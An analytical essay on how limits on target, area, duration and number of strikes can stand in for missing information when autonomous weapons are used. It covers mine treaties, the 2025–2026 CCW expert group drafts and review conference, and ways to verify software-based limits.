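A commander who cannot count on an operator's veto or learn enough about the valley can instead limit how the weapon is used, so that less information is needed. Nobody has to know who is in the village if the munition cannot reach it, or predict whether the tank crews will surrender at three o'clock if the munition shuts down at half past one. The ICRC's legal argument leads to limits of this kind, and the US directive also relies on weapons staying within a set area and period.

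### Tightening one deployment

Suppose the commander activates six munitions over the valley for two hours. They search within a radius of 5 km and dive on any large, hot engine on tracks. As in the earlier example, tanks arrive at random at an average of 0.8 an hour and harvesters at 0.2. If the munitions hit everything that matches, they will destroy 1.6 tanks and 0.4 harvesters on average. The table shows what happens when the commander tightens one limit and leaves the others unchanged. All the figures are invented for illustration.

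| Limit | Tanks hit | Harvesters hit | Share of strikes on harvesters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.6 | 0.4 | 20% |
| Target: a profile that rejects nine in ten harvesters but also one in five tanks | 1.28 | 0.04 | 3% |
| Area: a stretch of road without houses, where the munitions catch three in four tanks and one in four harvesters | 1.2 | 0.1 | 8% |
| Duration: 30 minutes | 0.4 | 0.1 | 20% |
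| Number of strikes: one | 0.69 | 0.17 | 20% |

With the narrower profile, the commander no longer has to know much about where the farm machines are. But the weapon misses a fifth of the tanks, and the change does not protect people standing beside a tank.

With the smaller area, the staff don't need to know who is indoors, because no houses are near enough for a blast to reach. The smaller area also leaves out a quarter of the tanks. But the staff had to find out where the houses are before they could choose that stretch of road.

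With the shorter period, the commander does not have to predict what will happen in the other 90 minutes, including any surrender or return of refugees. But the weapon misses three-quarters of the tanks it would have struck in the longer period. The share of mistaken strikes stays at 20%, because the shorter period excludes the same proportion of tanks and harvesters.

Capping the number of strikes does not give the commander any more information about what each strike will hit. The cap is still worth having because, if the target profile has an unnoticed flaw, a weapon limited to one strike instead of six can kill one driver rather than several.

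A limit on situations is harder to express in numbers. The ICRC would allow these weapons only where there are no civilians. In friendly territory, the commander might move the villagers out and close the farm tracks, and would then know that nobody was there. This is impossible in an enemy-held valley, so the limit could rule out the attack altogether.

With the narrower profile, the smaller area and the 30-minute limit combined, the munitions would hit an average of 0.0025 harvesters per activation, or one in every 400 activations. They would also hit only 0.24 tanks, 85% fewer than before. If a scout saw the tanks coming and the commander timed the 30 minutes to match their arrival, the munitions would hit about one tank, with the same small risk to harvesters. The limits therefore reduce the number of tanks hit much less when the commander knows when the tanks will arrive.

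Limits can therefore replace only part of the missing information, and setting them well requires some information. Repeated activations can also easily undo them. Four consecutive activations of 30 minutes carry the same risk as one of two hours unless somebody looks at the valley again between activations.

### Three treaties on mines

The user of a mine also decides without knowing who will set it off, and states have responded with several kinds of limits. Floating mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 kept sinking civilian ships after the war ended. In 1907 a convention signed at The Hague restricted automatic contact mines at sea, mainly by limiting how long they stayed dangerous. An unanchored mine had to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid it lost control of it, and an anchored mine had to become harmless as soon as it broke loose.

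The 1907 rules were much weaker on place and target. They forbade navies to lay mines off an enemy's coast with the "sole object" of intercepting commercial shipping, so a navy could comply by naming a second purpose. They didn't require navies to use mines that could distinguish warships from merchant ships, and they set no fixed time limit for anchored mines. Navies had to announce the danger zones once they stopped watching them, but only as soon as military needs allowed. During the First World War, both sides mined large parts of the North Sea.

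The 1996 protocol on landmines, part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, requires armies to limit either where they lay anti-personnel mines or how long the mines last. Armies must lay long-lasting mines in a marked area that soldiers watch, with a fence or something similar to keep civilians out. Elsewhere, the mines must have mechanisms that destroy or disable them. No more than one in ten may fail to destroy itself within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. Anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must always meet this standard.

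The protocol's rule on mines is the closest precedent for using limits in place of information. A mine may stay live for a long time inside a guarded fence, because the soldiers there know who has gone in. If there is no fence, the mine has to be short-lived because nobody has that information. The time limit is far from a perfect substitute, since an army that scattered 1,000 mines could comply with the protocol and still have 100 live ones on the ground after a month.

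The 1997 convention bans mines according to their target. Its members may never use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, regardless of where they would lay them or how soon the mines would destroy themselves. It does not cover anti-vehicle mines or mines that a soldier sets off by remote control. Its supporters considered the 1996 limits too weak and too complicated. They negotiated outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose decisions any state can block, and obtained a total ban, but the United States, Russia and China never joined.

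States can withdraw from a treaty that bans a weapon. Because of the threat from Russia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines.

### The draft of December 2025

The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 applied similar ideas to autonomous weapons. Its most important clause for the user's knowledge prohibits states from using such a weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as international humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. The clause needs both verbs because a commander may anticipate that a very large warhead will flatten a village but be unable to limit the damage. A commander may also be able to limit a munition to one field without being able to anticipate what it will hit there.

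A person can anticipate an effect without being certain of it. One delegation that wanted to keep the word "anticipate" argued that the legal standard is prospective and "not of perfect prediction", according to a United Nations transcript. This standard is close to the ICRC's test of reasonable foresight, and neither specifies how much foresight is enough.

Under the draft's next relevant clause, which follows the same reasoning as the table above, states should ensure that "those responsible" for using the weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, for example by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The draft sensibly gives no figures, since the danger depends heavily on the place. But because the clause uses "should" instead of "must", a state that set very generous limits would hardly be in breach. The plural "those" also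 means that people in a chain of command can each hold only part of the knowledge.

Under a further clause, the system must not be able to modify its mission parameters "significantly" without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. This protects the checks that staff made before activation. An engineer can program a limit in metres, but whether a change is significant depends on what is in the added area. Extending the search area by 200 metres up a bare hillside changes little, but extending it 200 metres towards a village could bring in twenty houses. "Human intervention" is also vague, since it could include a technician uploading a new target profile overnight without telling the commander.

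States should also ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. An army could therefore rely on a timer that destroys or disables the weapon, with no way for anyone to deactivate it sooner.

Another measure would confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC treats this as a restriction to military objectives by nature, but the wording is less exact. A lawyer could argue that a requisitioned truck is a military object while soldiers ride in it.

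The draft calls for evaluation that includes "realistic simulations of their use in operational environments", so that people understand what the weapon can and cannot do. Simulations are cheap and can cover thousands of cases, but they include only what somebody has modeled. If nobody models a tracked harvester, the simulations cannot show whether the munition would attack one. Under the training clauses, operators and the chain of command would learn the weapon's limitations in the circumstances where they expect to use it. That is the right aim, but the draft does not require testers to tell commanders which objects they left untested.

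The draft covers the weapon in much more detail than the place where it is used. It sets no maximum age for information about the people in the area, and it does not require the user to check the area again before activating the weapon a second time. The general duty to take precautions covers some of this, but a treaty meant to address missing information could reasonably have been more specific.

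### What the Group adopted in September 2026

The draft changed several times before the Group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented a near-final version on 3 September. Switzerland called it the minimum basis for moving forward, and Brazil said that any further dilution would be untenable, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The Group still cut more of the text before adopting it. The following week Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute" and that the Group had deleted important paragraphs, according to an automatic transcript of the preparatory meeting for the review conference (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

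The report very probably keeps the ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. The ban was in the July draft, and the ICRC called it essential. The chair did not mention it among the main changes on 3 September, and France later said the report contained clear prohibitions. The report also still requires control and human judgement, and the chair said that it specifies how people exercise them.

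It is less clear how much of the list of limits on targets, duration, area and number of strikes remains. The United States called the paragraphs on control a critical advance, while Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply control in practice. Both could be right if the report explains the concept of control well but gives commanders fewer instructions.

The limit on targets had disappeared by July, and the ICRC asked for its return. The ICRC also proposed its ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ban's wording, "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 convention. The changes that the chair announced on 3 September included neither proposal. The loss of the limit on targets is serious because, of all the limits in the table, it did the most to reduce mistaken strikes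 for the least military disadvantage.

The clauses on testing and understanding became weaker. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that delegations disagreed about the scope and method of testing, and that successive changes had limited it to simulations. In another United Nations transcript, a delegation asked to restore the word "realistic". On 3 September the chair also changed the duty to ensure that people understand the weapon into a duty to ensure that they *can* understand it, because understanding is "difficult to ensure". This change is easy to defend, since no government can guarantee what an officer has understood, but it would let an army comply by writing a good manual even if nobody read it.

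It is unclear what happened to the rule against a system changing its own mission parameters. In the near-final version, the chair preferred "material" to words such as "substantially", which he thought ambiguous. This would have been a small improvement, because a material change is arguably one that could have altered the commander's decision, whatever its size in metres. Türkiye still referred to the clause hours before the adoption, but France later listed such limits among the missing elements. Either the limit was dropped in the final hours or it survived in a form that France thought too weak to count.

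France also said that the report leaves out reviews of modified systems, the technical characteristics of tests, and the practical side of accountability. The United States agreed that states still had to decide when and how to review modifications. This matters for recognition software, because a legal review is a poor guide to a target profile that has changed since the review.

The chair removed one other paragraph because of its wording. Under the December version, states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already have.

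The description of an autonomous weapon may have become broader when "operating together" replaced "functionally integrated". Aurel Sari explains in EJIL: Talk! that a weather station sending data to a missile battery would not have counted as part of the weapon under the old wording, because the battery can fire without it, but might count under the new wording. The chair said that the new words mean the same as the old ones, but Sari doubts this. If Sari is right, a limit on "the weapon" might have to apply to a whole network of sensors and computers.

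Türkiye said that the elements do not create legal obligations or expand existing ones, according to a United Nations transcript, and Panama also called them non-binding. Human Rights Watch said in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the progress of the talks but was a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

### The review conference of November 2026

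By then many governments wanted to start negotiating. In September 2025, Brazil had told the Group on behalf of 42 states that the draft was already a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the number of states had grown to over 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 members of the convention among them. The two counts are not independent, because Automated Decision Research is the monitoring team of Stop Killer Robots.

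The United Nations transcript of the September meeting shows that the members disagreed about what should come next. Austria, South Africa and Panama wanted a mandate to negotiate. Austria argued that another round of discussion would settle nothing, and Panama proposed limiting the Group to five days of meetings if there was another round. Switzerland also wanted negotiations, and was open to combining binding rules with political commitments. France preferred a negotiating mandate but would accept something less.

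On the other side, Russia wanted the Group to remain a forum for discussion. India asked for more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatising new technology. The United States called for a multi-year mandate with more sessions, specialist subgroups, and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law. China asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept. Türkiye had already said that the work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

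The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and was due to end on Friday the 20th, but according to Jurist the decision came on Saturday. The members gave the Group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had led the call for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the convention works by consensus, so opposition from the United States and Russia was enough to prevent a treaty mandate.

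Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the result as a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted. The result is closer to what the United States had asked for than to what Austria wanted, although the Group now has to produce some kind of instrument.

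Any member of the convention can block a treaty there, so supporters of one could negotiate elsewhere, as they did over mines. South Africa and South Korea warned in September that this would fragment the effort. The states most likely to use these weapons may also stay away from talks outside the convention.

### Whether the limits should be binding

Opponents of new rules argue that existing law is enough. In 2025 the United States pointed out that international humanitarian law does not itself require human control. The United Kingdom accepted this but replied that armed forces need human control to comply with the law, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. The December draft reflected this distinction. The chair moved the clause on human control from the part that restates existing law to the part specific to autonomous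 weapons, according to the group's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

The American point is correct, but careful officers can still disagree about how existing law applies to the valley. A binding rule that limited these weapons to military objectives by nature would settle many such disagreements in advance. It would also forbid some attacks that are lawful today, such as one on a convoy of requisitioned trucks in an empty desert.

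Binding limits would also ease competition between armies. A commander who limits munitions to 30 minutes of searching while the enemy's search for nine hours gives up targets, and the pressure to loosen the limit grows if the war goes badly. A treaty gives each side some reason to expect the same restraint from the other. This works only if the likely enemy has joined, so opposition from the United States and Russia weakens this argument for limits as well as the prospects of a treaty. A state that expects to fight Russia could reasonably doubt that it would gain anything by accepting limits alone. Five European countries left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines over the same concern.

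Critics also fear that rules written now will exclude better weapons later. Hua made this argument against a duty to keep a human override. The argument is much less convincing against a limit on targets, because better recognition software would still miss many changes in an object's legal status. It is most convincing against fixed numerical limits, because a treaty that allowed every autonomous weapon 30 minutes of operation would be too strict for a ship at sea and far too lenient over a town.

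A better rule on duration would require the user to set a time limit for each activation, base it on recent observations, and observe the area again before reactivating the weapon. This rule would be less definite than a fixed number, and governments could apply it badly. But the limit would then depend on the information it is supposed to replace.

Another reason the ICRC gives for binding rules is that police forces and armed groups might acquire autonomous weapons that target people. Limits on use would give little protection against an armed group, which could remove the timer. Restrictions on making and transferring the weapons would give more, because they affect what the group can obtain. In September the chair removed the paragraph on these restrictions, and Armenia regretted that the revised text did not address transfers.

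### Checking limits that exist only in software

An inspector can walk along the fence around a minefield and test whether a batch of mines destroys itself within 30 days. A time limit on a loitering munition is harder to verify, because a munition limited to 30 minutes may look identical to one limited to nine hours, and a soldier can change the limit by typing a different number.

The GGE on LAWS draft left each state to check itself. Its measures were national legal reviews, voluntary exchanges about those reviews, and internal investigations of incidents. States could withhold information to protect national security or commercial secrets. Some governments objected even to these measures. On 3 September the chair shortened one of the last paragraphs, apparently the one on investigations, to keep its essence "without dictating or interfering in internal matters", according to the United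 Nations transcript. The next day Türkiye stated that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data.

Physical limits are the easiest to verify. A battery that lasts 30 minutes limits a munition to 30 minutes of flight whatever its software does, and an inspector can measure the battery. However, an army could not use the same munition for a longer search over open sea. A small battery also does not keep the munition out of a village or stop it from diving on a harvester.

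Inspectors could examine the software in a random sample of weapons. If an army had secretly altered one munition in 20, inspectors who checked 59 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered munition. But the result would hold only for the day of the inspection, because the army could send every munition a new version the next day. Knowledge about software therefore goes out of date much as knowledge about a village does.

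Inspectors could detect later changes to the software with a *cryptographic hash*, a short code calculated from a file that changes if even one character of the file is altered. A state could test its software in front of observers and deposit the hash with a neutral body. Inspectors could later compare it with the hash of the software in a munition from the front. They would not need to see the source code, which answers part of Türkiye's objection. The comparison would show whether the software had changed, but only the earlier test could show whether it keeps the weapon within its limits. Inspectors would also have to read the munition's memory directly, because altered software could be written to report the approved hash.

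The settings for each attack need a separate check, because the same approved software can accept a period of 30 minutes or nine hours. Before activation, the staff could record the area, the period, the version of the target profile, the maximum number of strikes and the time of the last survey. They would add a long random number to the record, so that an enemy could not guess its contents from the hash, and send only the hash to the neutral body. If a munition later hit a bus, investigators could ask for the record and use the hash to check whether anyone had rewritten it after the attack.

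Suppose the record in the valley limits the munition to the northern stretch of road from 1.00 to 1.30, but villagers film it diving on a bus beside the school at 2.10. Investigators would know, without reading any code, that the munition had failed or that the record was false. If it had instead hit the bus on the northern stretch at 1.20, the limits would have worked as intended, and investigators would check the target profile and the last survey of the road.

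A state with something to hide could leave an activation unregistered or refuse to hand over the record. Public footage and wreckage would still show that a strike had happened, and the missing record would count against the state, though it would prove little about the attack. Armed forces would also worry that the timing of the hashes revealed how often they were attacking. They could reduce this risk by sending meaningless hashes at regular intervals.

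Networked weapons would be harder to check, because the limit on the search area may exist only in a distant computer that confirms targets for an armed drone. Inspectors could find the drone in working order without finding anything in it that enforces the limit. If the machines can swap roles, the staff might not know before an attack which one will enforce it. An army could avoid this by storing the area and the expiry time in every armed drone and programming each one not to strike outside them, whatever the rest of the network reports. False GPS signals could still cause a drone to strike outside the permitted area.
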